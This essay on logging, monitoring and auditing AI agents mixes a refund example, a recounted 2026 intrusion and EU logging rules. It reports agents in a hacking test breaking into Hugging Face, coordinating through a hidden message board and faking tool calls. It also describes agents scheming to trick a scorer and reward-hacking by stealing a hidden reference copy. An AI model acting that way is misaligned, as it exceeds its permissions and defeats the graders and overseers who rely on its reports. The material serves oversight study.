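Nobody read the lamp shop's record of the refund for nine days. Logs restore oversight only if somebody reads them, recognises a mistake and can still act on it.

### Twelve days of reading

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between July 9 and July 13. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break. That is more than seven weeks of ordinary working days. The attackers averaged nearly three actions a minute, so someone reading at that pace from the start would have fallen further behind every hour.

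Two sets of logs survived. Hugging Face had its own server logs, and while its staff were shutting the attackers out, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the attackers had used as a base. By matching the two sets, investigators could connect commands to their effects. The figure of 17,600 covers only what they recovered, and it doesn't show how much is missing.

Hugging Face used its own AI agents to read the records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days, but the disclosure gives no error rate. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found that most of the attackers' actions had failed, so much of the work was ruling things out.

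The investigators first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need one. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* points out that Hugging Face is a major platform for open models and benefits from this advice. The advice is still sensible for security logs, though a log of customer refunds is unlikely to trigger the same filters.

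### The other half of the evidence

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it didn't know which model was responsible. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills and didn't know they had attacked Hugging Face. Each company held half of the evidence. OpenAI discovered the connection on July 20, a week after the attack ended, when its staff contacted Hugging Face about credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

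About 700 agents took part in the attack, coordinating through an improvised message board. Hugging Face inferred from its evidence that the attacker wanted to steal the solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which drew on transcripts at OpenAI that included the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many were already confident that their task was impossible. OpenAI's account still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, so even investigators with access to the reasoning traces disagree about the motive.

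Wijk and colleagues, who work at the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They spent roughly $400,000 of computing credits on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search these records. They say a similar investigation would have been infeasible in that time without AI.

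But the researchers also say these AI reviewers were often unreliable. The reviewers made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to check. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them, although they did not notice it lying. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

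The researchers lacked the evidence to answer some questions. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained tool calls that agents had faked as small experiments. The fakes the researchers found were obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, and neither account explains the difference. The researchers also could not run the model behind most of the attack, so they could not replay its decisions. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to do this, and to have complete transcripts and interviews with staff.

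### How many refunds to read

The lamp shop has far fewer records, but its staff have other work to do. Suppose the agent issues 2,000 refunds a month and a supervisor reads a random sample. If a share p of refunds go to the wrong order, the chance that one randomly chosen refund is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one mistake is therefore:

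1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the supervisor has to read at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) refunds, which is about 3 ÷ p when mistakes are rare:

| Frequency of the mistake | Refunds to read for a 95% chance | Time at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | nearly 3 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 29 years |

These numbers hold only if the supervisor recognises every mistake. A supervisor who notices only half of them has to read twice as many refunds, 5,990 instead of 2,995. If the shop kept only its original audit log, no sample would be large enough, because those entries don't mention the customer's other order.

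A sample without mistakes is useful too. After 299 correct refunds, the supervisor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. Wijk and colleagues used a sample to check whether they had the right transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one, and concluded that their agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 is large enough for this, because if they had found all 100, the missing share would probably be below 3%.

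Sampling is a good way to measure common faults but a poor way to catch rare, expensive ones. If one refund in 10,000 paid out a hundred times the right amount, the shop would probably learn about it from its bank rather than from a sample of the records.

### Risk-based selection and alerts

The supervisor can find more mistakes by reading refunds with a known warning sign than by choosing refunds at random. The full refund record includes the number of the customer's orders that fit the complaint, and a number above one is a warning sign. Suppose 200 of the month's 2,000 refunds have this sign, and they include 18 of the month's 20 mistakes. The supervisor would find 18 mistakes by reading those 200, compared with about two in a random sample of the same size.

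The other two mistakes have a different cause, so the supervisor will never find them with this rule. The supervisor also can't work out the overall error rate from refunds chosen because they looked risky. It makes sense to spend most of the reading time on risky refunds and some of it on a random sample.

An alert applies a rule to events as they happen and notifies someone when one matches. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose an alert goes off for 90% of wrong refunds and 5% of correct ones. If 20 of a month's 2,000 refunds are wrong, it will go off 117 times, 18 for wrong refunds and 99 for correct ones. Staff who find nothing wrong in about 17 out of 20 alerts may stop opening them.

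| Method | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Measuring error rates; finding unexpected faults | Misses rare faults |
| Risk-based selection | Finding more faults of a known kind | Misses faults nobody has thought of |
| Alert | Speed | False alarms; somebody has to respond |

At Hugging Face, an AI system that sorts security events detected an intrusion by connecting several signals. The attackers had moved through the company's systems over a weekend. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

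OpenAI's monitoring also produced alerts, but people misjudged the first one. On June 27, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were using an internal software store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the software store offline and blocked the weakness the agents had used. It restarted the tests on July 7, and within a day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the first board was, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

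On June 27, the responders needed a rule for deciding when to stop an agent, and someone with the authority to apply it. More logging would not have helped, because they had already found the message board.

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found new ways in which the models had cheated during training. It does not describe any alarm that this other misconduct had set off. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It broke into the place where the copy was stored, submitted the original code and received a reward, which made the behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI says that hindsight improved its search, so a monitor that looks only for known methods of cheating will probably miss some new ones.

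### When the test is wrong

Reading logs can also show that a failure was not the agent's fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the airline version of τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and makes changes, and it must follow a written policy. The researchers scored agents by the share of tasks they completed in all five attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score only 0.8⁵, or 33%.

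Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, including one that didn't specify which reservation to cancel, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means the agents had averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty ones.

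The corrected score may be a little too high. The AI reviewers were instructed to consider only failed runs, so they could find tasks where a good agent was wrongly marked as failing, but not tasks where a bad agent was wrongly marked as passing. Still, a company that chose an agent based on the original scores would have had a badly distorted view of what these agents could do.

The logs also showed how agents responded when the simulated customer pressed them to break the policy, which happened on 13 of the sound tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old now, but a shop would want to know how often any agent that handles money gives in this way.

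Kirgis and colleagues recommend four principles for this kind of analysis, which also suit a company reviewing its own agent:

1. **Decide what the analysis should establish.** Someone searching for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, should accept false alarms in order to miss as little as possible. Someone measuring an error rate has to keep both false alarms and misses low.
2. **Check that the logs contain what the question requires.** To judge whether an agent cheated, a reviewer needs all of its instructions.
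3. **Write down how to label each case, and test the labels against human judgement.** The researchers start with a broad question, read examples and narrow it to specific conditions. People then check the labels, preferably on logs that nobody used to write the rules.
4. **Measure how the labels relate to outcomes.** In the lamp shop's invented month, 9% of refunds were wrong when several orders fitted the complaint, compared with 0.11% of the rest, so the risk was 81 times as high. This doesn't prove that the second order caused the mistakes, which would take an experiment such as the replays in the previous section.

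Kirgis and colleagues also answer three objections, including that developers should simply build better tests. They agree in theory, but argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Another objection is that only results matter, so an agent that wins by an unexpected route has still won. They reply that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depended on a lucky or dangerous shortcut may not carry over.

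The objection that applies most directly to companies is that long logs require AI reviewers, which make mistakes and need reviewers themselves. Having them read everything is also expensive. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra test runs. They don't claim that log analysis is sufficient.

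Their figures only partly support this reply. They compared their manual review with reviews by two AI models and a team at Amazon that had independently checked the same tasks. Precision is the share of a reviewer's flagged tasks that the manual review also found faulty, and recall is the share of the 25 faulty tasks that the reviewer flagged.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Agreement with manual review |
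|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 72% |

The manual review found fault with exactly half of the tasks, so random guessing would agree with it about 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with it nearly as often as the other human team did. Both models flagged many sound tasks but missed few faulty ones, which is acceptable if a person checks everything they flag. The recall figures may be too high, though, because Kirgis and colleagues started their manual review from a list that AI reviewers had produced.

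### Finding the step that caused the failure

Reading the log of a failed task to identify where it went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution, is harder. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error makes the task fail. Step accuracy is how often a reviewer picks that step. Agent accuracy is how often the reviewer picks a step by the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps.

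If the lamp shop's agent had also claimed $84 from the courier, it would have made three mistakes: the refund, the claim and the reply to the customer. A reviewer would have to recognise that the refund came first and led to the other two.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, the first large test of whether models can find the agent and step responsible for a failure. It uses failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The human annotators each spent 23 to 31 hours on the logs, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and sometimes disagreed with each other. Some of the models' answers may therefore have been marked wrong because of a debatable label.

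In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to find and classify every error in a trace. Four people with experience in debugging software marked 841 errors in 148 traces in the OpenTelemetry format. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the type and the location right 11% of the time. Some traces were too long for a model's input. The annotators agreed well with one another, perhaps because it is easier to spot an error than to decide which of several errors caused the task to fail.

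Later researchers tried to label the step that caused a failure without relying on opinion. *AgenTracer* uses counterfactual replay, and its abstract reports that leading reasoning models' accuracy is generally below 10%. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, starts with successful runs. Its developers inserted a known error into each and kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew which step was responsible. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with 18 types of error. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and information left over from building the test can reveal the faulty step. In *BLADE* (2026), the researchers removed such clues and also withheld the correct answer to the task, which a supervisor reviewing a real failure may not know either.

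Results from October 2026 are better but still low. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives these figures on Who&When for a version of its system that asks a model directly:

| Logs from | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that people designed | 53.45% | 18.97% |
| Systems that software generated | 42.06% | 29.35% |

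The paper's full method, which models how an error spreads from step to step, had the highest step accuracy of the methods compared. But every method's step accuracy was well below its agent accuracy.

These results don't contradict what Kirgis and colleagues say about AI reviewers, because they concern different questions. "Why did this task fail?" is open-ended, and the answer could be anywhere in a long log. "Did the agent pay without asking when more than one order fitted?" has a yes-or-no answer that a reviewer can check against two or three lines. The shop should give AI reviewers narrow questions based on mistakes it already understands, and have people investigate other failures. The refund trace has only six events, so the shop's supervisor has a much easier job than the annotators of Who&When.

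### Acting before the money leaves

Reviewing a log can't stop an action that is already complete, such as a payment that has gone out. According to OpenAI, its agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrative control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. A team that read its logs every morning could have missed all of this while it was happening. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recovered action came on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. That was four and a half days after the first recovered action.

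How much a delay matters depends on whether the shop can reverse the action. If the agent cancels the wrong order, staff can usually reinstate it. If it pays $84 instead of $48, the shop can ask for the $36 difference, but the customer may refuse. If it sends one customer's address to another, nobody can take the information back. A dollar limit doesn't account for this, since revealing an address costs the shop nothing at the time.

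For actions that are hard to reverse, the shop can use a hold, which delays the action until someone has checked it. In the invented month, holding every refund with more than one matching order would mean about seven checks a day, which would take around a quarter of an hour at two minutes each. Staff could catch the same 18 mistakes that the supervisor could have found by reading those records later, but before the money left the shop's account.

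The checks would make 182 customers wait even though the agent had proposed exactly what they were owed, and staff may start clicking through the checks without reading them, as people do with approval prompts.

An undo period is less disruptive. The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way, and the payment service waits an hour before sending it. Staff can cancel the refund during that hour, but only if something, such as an alert, prompts them to look.

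A second AI model can check actions faster than people can. OpenAI's Codex has an optional reviewer, similar to Claude Code's automated check, for tool calls that need special permission. OpenAI ran this reviewer on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI was assessing its own product on an incident it already understood. The reviewer was off during the original tests. Because an attack takes many steps, a reviewer that stops the agent at the first flagged action doesn't have to catch every dangerous one. But it has only one chance to catch a wrong refund, which is a single tool call.

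Checks made before an agent acts still depend on someone having read old logs. On March 6, the lamp shop had no reason to hold refunds that matched two orders, because nobody there knew that the agent got them wrong. The investigator discovered this by reading the record of a refund the shop had already paid.

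## What laws and standards require to be recorded

The lamp shop learned from the $84 refund because it had kept a full record, but few laws would have required one. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, requires automatic logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. The shop's refund agent isn't one of them, and even for high-risk systems the Act rarely specifies what a log must contain.

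### Article 12 of the AI Act

The logging rule is short. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
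- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Article 12 states these purposes, but the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes. For example, the text doesn't settle whether the order list in a refund record is relevant to the third purpose.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. For these systems, the log must include at least:

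- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

This list is much easier to check, but it omits the software version and the strength of the match, so a doubtful match and a near-certain one could look the same in the log. It also requires the input to be recorded only when the system finds a match. An investigator who wanted to know why the system had failed to recognise someone might have no image to examine.

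Article 12 covers the ability to log, while Articles 19 and 26 determine who must keep the logs. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Neither has to obtain the other's logs, so a deployer may comply with Article 26 while holding only some of the system's logs.

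Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for the refund, which was discovered after nine days, but not for the January 2026 incident, which Anthropic discovered in August from its stored transcripts.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't specify what records to keep for this purpose. A deployer that kept only the model's name and the result would have little basis for an explanation.

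### Later dates, and agents outside the rules

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to support them were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets two new dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, for stand-alone systems in the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement.
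- **August 2, 2028**, for systems built into products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

The new regulation moves machinery under separate rules. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including the duty to keep logs, to those rules by the second date.

Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company could therefore introduce a hiring agent in November 2027 without having to keep logs under the Act. An agent that gets a new model every few months may soon lose this exemption.

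Many agents fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. The class depends on what a system is for, and the Act doesn't treat autonomy in itself as a high-risk use. Agents that write code, book travel or answer customers are usually outside the class, even if they can spend money or delete data.

If the lamp shop sold to EU consumers and let an agent decide who was creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that agent would be high-risk. An agent that only looked for fraudulent refunds would not be, because the credit category exempts fraud detection. A system in a listed use can also be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, unless it profiles people.

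For products, the 2026 regulation narrows the class further. A system used only for convenience, automation or efficiency, without a safety role, doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The European Union mentions agents by name only in an annex to the regulation, which lists "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies. The list is used to describe which systems an outside assessor is qualified to examine, and it adds no logging requirements.

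The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It has a new power to order these providers to keep the data and documents it needs to assess compliance with the Act. This power could affect agents outside the high-risk class. It could stop a provider from deleting its logs during an investigation, but it can't recover information that was never recorded.

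### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows a standard the Commission has accepted gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities start by assuming that it meets the matching legal requirement.

ISO/IEC 24970 gives the international technical specification for logging, and the European standard EN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). Smith reports that by June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, still listed both as under development.

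The European standard for logging is behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the AI Act standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026, with a small group helping to finish six of the most delayed drafts. But the catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18229-1* gives May 30, 2027 as the expected publication date, about six months before the first logging duties apply. The Commission must then review the text before the standard can give anyone a presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The first AI Act standard to be approved, in June 2026, covers quality management, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports.

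#### ISO/IEC 24970

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft international standard that went to a vote in November 2025, lists the possible components of a log entry as a timestamp, the source, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity level. The data can include inputs, outputs and decisions. Providers must choose which events to log on the basis of risk, which the draft calls the "primary driver". The draft requires them to link entries only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

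Documentation is the main safeguard against providers choosing to log only what suits them. The provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of those to log. It must also specify how the system reacts if, for example, the log's memory fills up. An auditor can then challenge a gap in the log by disputing the provider's reasoning, though this is harder than pointing to an empty compulsory field.

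The information to log mostly concerns faults. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German engineering association, lists error codes, error messages, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Nothing failed on March 6, so most of these fields would have been empty. They would have been very useful if the order database had refused a lookup.

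The draft lists other events that trigger logging, including user requests and their outcomes, unusual inputs and human interventions. A careful provider could log the whole refund by recording these events. VDE also notes that the standard sets no fixed schema, so two careful providers may produce logs that no single program can read.

#### EN 18229-1

The European draft's definition of traceability matters more than its list of events. For the purposes of Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

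The refund agent would pass both tests, because it was the approved version and refunding damaged lamps was its job. A log could meet this definition without showing the second lamp, but NIST's definition of an audit trail is stricter.

The definition gives a reason to record the system's version, although Article 12 doesn't mention version numbers. Nobody can verify that a system matches the approved version without knowing which version ran.

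The draft also defines harm narrowly, as injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. It includes damage to property only when that can lead to one of the others. A provider looking for hazards under this definition could reasonably leave out a loss of $36.

An "event" includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so an agent's failure to ask which order a customer meant could qualify. When a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months.

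The draft also requires providers to keep reassessing which events they log. Providers are meant to identify hazards using a separate risk management standard, which was still under development in July 2026.

### Cars and trading firms

Older rules for two other kinds of automation name the fields directly.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed while the driver does something else. The driver must take over on request. Every such car must have a recorder that logs events including switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe failure.

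Each entry must give the event, the reason where the regulation lists one, the date and the time, accurate to within one second. The software version at that moment must also be identifiable. An entry might look like this:

```
2026-03-06  14:02:11 UTC
event       request for driver to take over
reason      driver not present or unbuckled
software    version 4.2
```

The manufacturer's software selects this reason from a short list of conditions it can detect, such as an unfastened seat belt, so the reason is quite different from a model's explanation of itself. The regulation also requires the data to be protected against tampering and to survive a crash of a specified severity.

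These fields show clearly whether the car or the person was driving, but they give much less information about why the car acted as it did. If the car braked hard for a plastic bag, the record would show an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation doesn't require the camera image that would show the bag, so that image could be missing, like the order list.

Since 2018, EU Delegated Regulation 2017/590 has required an investment firm's report on each transaction to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. This lets a regulator investigating suspicious trades find out who decided on them, even if it was a program. Trading venues must keep similar information on orders, including those that never lead to a trade.

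The firm gives each algorithm an identifying code, which must be unique to one set of software code or one trading strategy. The firm must use the identifying code consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm. This avoids the problem of not knowing which program acted when several share an account such as `svc-shop`.

If a person and an algorithm both take part in executing a trade, the firm has to determine which is primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand. A shop would benefit from the same rule for refunds above $100, deciding before any dispute whether the agent that proposed the refund or the employee who clicked "approve" is primarily responsible.

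A companion rule, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, covers changes to trading software. For each material change, the firm must be able to determine when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. A similar change log would have helped after someone altered Grok's system prompt.

The trading rules don't require firms to record why an algorithm placed an order. They also predate the use of language models as agents, and it is unclear whether a firm that edits a system prompt has created a new algorithm that needs a new code.

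### Guidance written for agents

Regulators and researchers have begun to give more specific advice on agents, though little of it is binding.

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms under government supervision, gives the most concrete guidance. In its 2026 oversight report, it suggests that firms using generative AI store logs of prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review the outputs. For agents, it asks firms to consider how to track actions and decisions, and where to involve a person. It also warns that an agent's reasoning over many steps can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. The report creates no new legal duties, but firms would be unwise to ignore the concerns their regulator lists in it.

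Singapore has contributed two documents. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, recommends recording the most detail about reasoning, but no authority enforces it because it is a statement of principles and research priorities by scientists.

The other document, the government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, is voluntary guidance for companies, published in January 2026. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to an accountable person or department. Companies should monitor and log what their agents do, and require human approval before important steps such as payments or irreversible actions. The framework also recommends checking whether this oversight works, which is sensible given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved.

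NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, its cybersecurity centre asked how agents could log their actions and intentions in a way that others can verify, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. Kühlewind and Birkholz try to answer the second question in their Internet-Draft. A better log format can't fully solve the first, because an agent's "intention" is usually a statement by the model.

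NIST's older catalogue of safeguards is more specific. It lists six items that many US federal systems must include in their audit records, whether or not they use AI.

### The fields compared

In this table, "required" means a binding text names the field, and "advised" means guidance recommends it. "Absent" means the text doesn't name the field, even if a broader duty might cover it.

| Regime | Inputs | Version | Tool calls or other actions | Confidence | Reasons | Human approval |
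|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | required for matches | absent | absent | absent | absent | required: who verified |
| UN Regulation 157 | absent | required | required: listed events | absent | required: from a fixed list | absent |
| EU trading rules | absent | required: algorithm code | required: orders and trades | absent | absent | required for software changes |
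| NIST's catalogue | absent | absent | required: event and outcome | absent | absent | absent |
| FINRA's 2026 report | advised | advised | advised | absent | absent | advised |

The table leaves out the two draft standards because they let each provider's risk assessment determine most of what is recorded. If the table included the Singapore Consensus and Singapore's framework, the Consensus would be marked "advised" for reasons, and the framework would be marked "advised" for actions and human approval.

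These laws and standards most often require a record of actions, and none requires a record of confidence. Omitting confidence does little harm, because stated confidence has predicted success poorly in coding agents. The general lack of a requirement to save inputs is more serious. The order list was the most useful evidence in the refund case, but among these regimes only FINRA's guidance would have prompted an ordinary business to save the model's full input. The closest binding rule applies to biometric matches.

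### Fixed fields or risk assessment?

The best reason to let risk assessment determine what is logged is that a general law has to cover many kinds of systems. The fields in Regulation 157 would be useless for an agent that screens job applications. ISO/IEC 24970 adds that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that the answer may change as users, conditions and connected systems change. Logging also costs money and can slow a system down. A list fixed in 2020 would probably have left out tool descriptions and an agent's memory, and a company that recorded everything on the list might have seen no reason to add them.

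But a risk assessment can select only the events that somebody thought of. If the lamp shop had logged only known risks, it would have discarded the order list. A complete log might also embarrass the company making the assessment.

Fixed fields reduce both problems. A company records them before it knows which will matter, and an inspector can check for them without debating what counts as a risk. They also make records comparable. When a trade passes through several firms, a regulator can find the responsible algorithm in each firm's report without learning each firm's way of describing it.

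Fixed fields are harder to specify for agents than for the machines covered by the two older regimes, because each regime concerns one type of machine and a narrow set of questions, while agents do far more varied work. But that work has a fairly uniform structure, in which a model receives an input, a scaffold runs tool calls, and somebody has given the agent permission to act. The same few fields would therefore fit a refund, a flight booking and a change to a program.

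For agents that can spend money or change important records, lawmakers should require logs to include at least the input as the model received it, the versions of the model and its surrounding software, the tool calls with their results, and the authority for each action. A risk assessment could determine what else to record, including whether to keep confidence and reasoning traces, whose value varies between models. The AI Act already combines the two approaches, with a general logging duty for most high-risk systems and a fixed minimum for remote biometric identification.

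The strongest objection to such a core concerns its first item, the model's full input, which can contain everything a customer wrote. Any law that required companies to record it would also have to limit who may read it and how long they may keep it.

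## Privacy, retention and access to the records

The refund record explains the $84 mistake because it contains the customer's message and the order list word for word. Both are personal data, and a longer conversation could add a home address or a remark about the customer's health. If the scaffold saves the whole request it sent to the payment service, the log may also contain the access token, the secret string the agent uses to issue refunds, and anyone who can read the log could then use it to issue refunds too.

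An investigator needs to know which token the scaffold used but never needs the token itself, so the software should log an identifier instead. The customer's words are harder to protect this way because the investigator needs to read them.

### Four ways to store the same refund

The shop can store everything, redact the text (replace sensitive items with labels), store only hashes, or encrypt the text with a key that it can later destroy.

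| Method | What the record still proves | What it can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything | What the model received and what it did | Only what no log contains, such as the model's true reasons |
| Redact | The order of the steps, and whatever the remaining text shows | A decision that depended on the removed text |
| Hashes only | That a text produced later is the one the model received | Almost anything, if nobody kept the text |
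| Encrypt, then destroy the key | That an entry existed and nobody has changed its encrypted form | What the entry contained |

How much redaction costs depends on the labels. A program that masks every order number the same way leaves this:

```
find_orders    [ORDER], [ORDER]
issue_refund   [ORDER], $84.00
```

The investigator can see that there were two orders but not which one the agent paid. Consistent labels preserve the explanation:

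```
find_orders    [ORDER-1] floor lamp, [ORDER-2] table lamp
issue_refund   [ORDER-1], $84.00
```

Someone with access to the order database could still identify the customer from the time and the amount, so this protects only against a casual reader. Redaction programs also miss things, especially in free text.

The March 2026 version of Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records and replaces them, and even the agent's reasoning, with hashes. A company that needs the text for debugging has to keep it in a separate system with its own access controls. If the lamp shop followed the draft and kept no such system, its investigator would have only a hash of the order list and could not learn that the list included a table lamp.

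### Guessing what a hash hides

A hash protects a short value poorly, because anyone can compute the hash of every likely value and look for a match. The shop's order numbers consist of "A-" and four digits, which allows only 10,000 of them. At ten million hashes a second, a modest assumption for one computer, trying them all takes a thousandth of a second. Trying all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers takes about 17 minutes.

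The worked example in Sharif's draft accidentally shows how a reader can identify hashed values without being told what they are. In the example, which describes a £500 payment, the hash that stands for the agent's reasoning begins with the same 16 characters as the SHA-256 hash of the digit "1". The hash of the payment's parameters matches that of "2" in the same way. These values are surely placeholders.

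The usual remedy is to add a long random value, known as a salt, before hashing:

h = H(r, "A-1024")

If r has 128 random bits, a guesser who doesn't know it faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities for each order number. The shop must store r away from the log, because if r is stored beside the hash, as it often is in password files, the guesser is back to 10,000 attempts. Once the shop destroys r, guessing becomes hopeless, but the shop can no longer prove that the hash belonged to A-1024.

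### Deleting an entry without breaking the log

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people require a company to erase their data in some circumstances. But removing an entry from a hash chain looks like tampering. Sharif addresses this with a "tombstone", a stub that keeps the entry's identifier, time and links, gives the reason for deletion, and stores the old entry's hash so that a checking program accepts the gap.

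A tombstone proves that an entry existed at that point, but not that the customer asked for its deletion. A shop could give the same reason to hide something, so an auditor should ask to see the erasure request. If the rest of the entry is predictable, someone could also recover the deleted data by guessing it and checking each guess against the old hash.

The shop can avoid the gap by encrypting each customer's text with a separate key and computing the hash chain from the encrypted version. To erase the text, it destroys the key. Every hash still matches, including those a witness holds, and the copies in old backups become unreadable along with the original. This works only if no copy of the key survives and no unencrypted copy of the text exists elsewhere, such as in an email. Losing the key by accident also destroys the evidence permanently.

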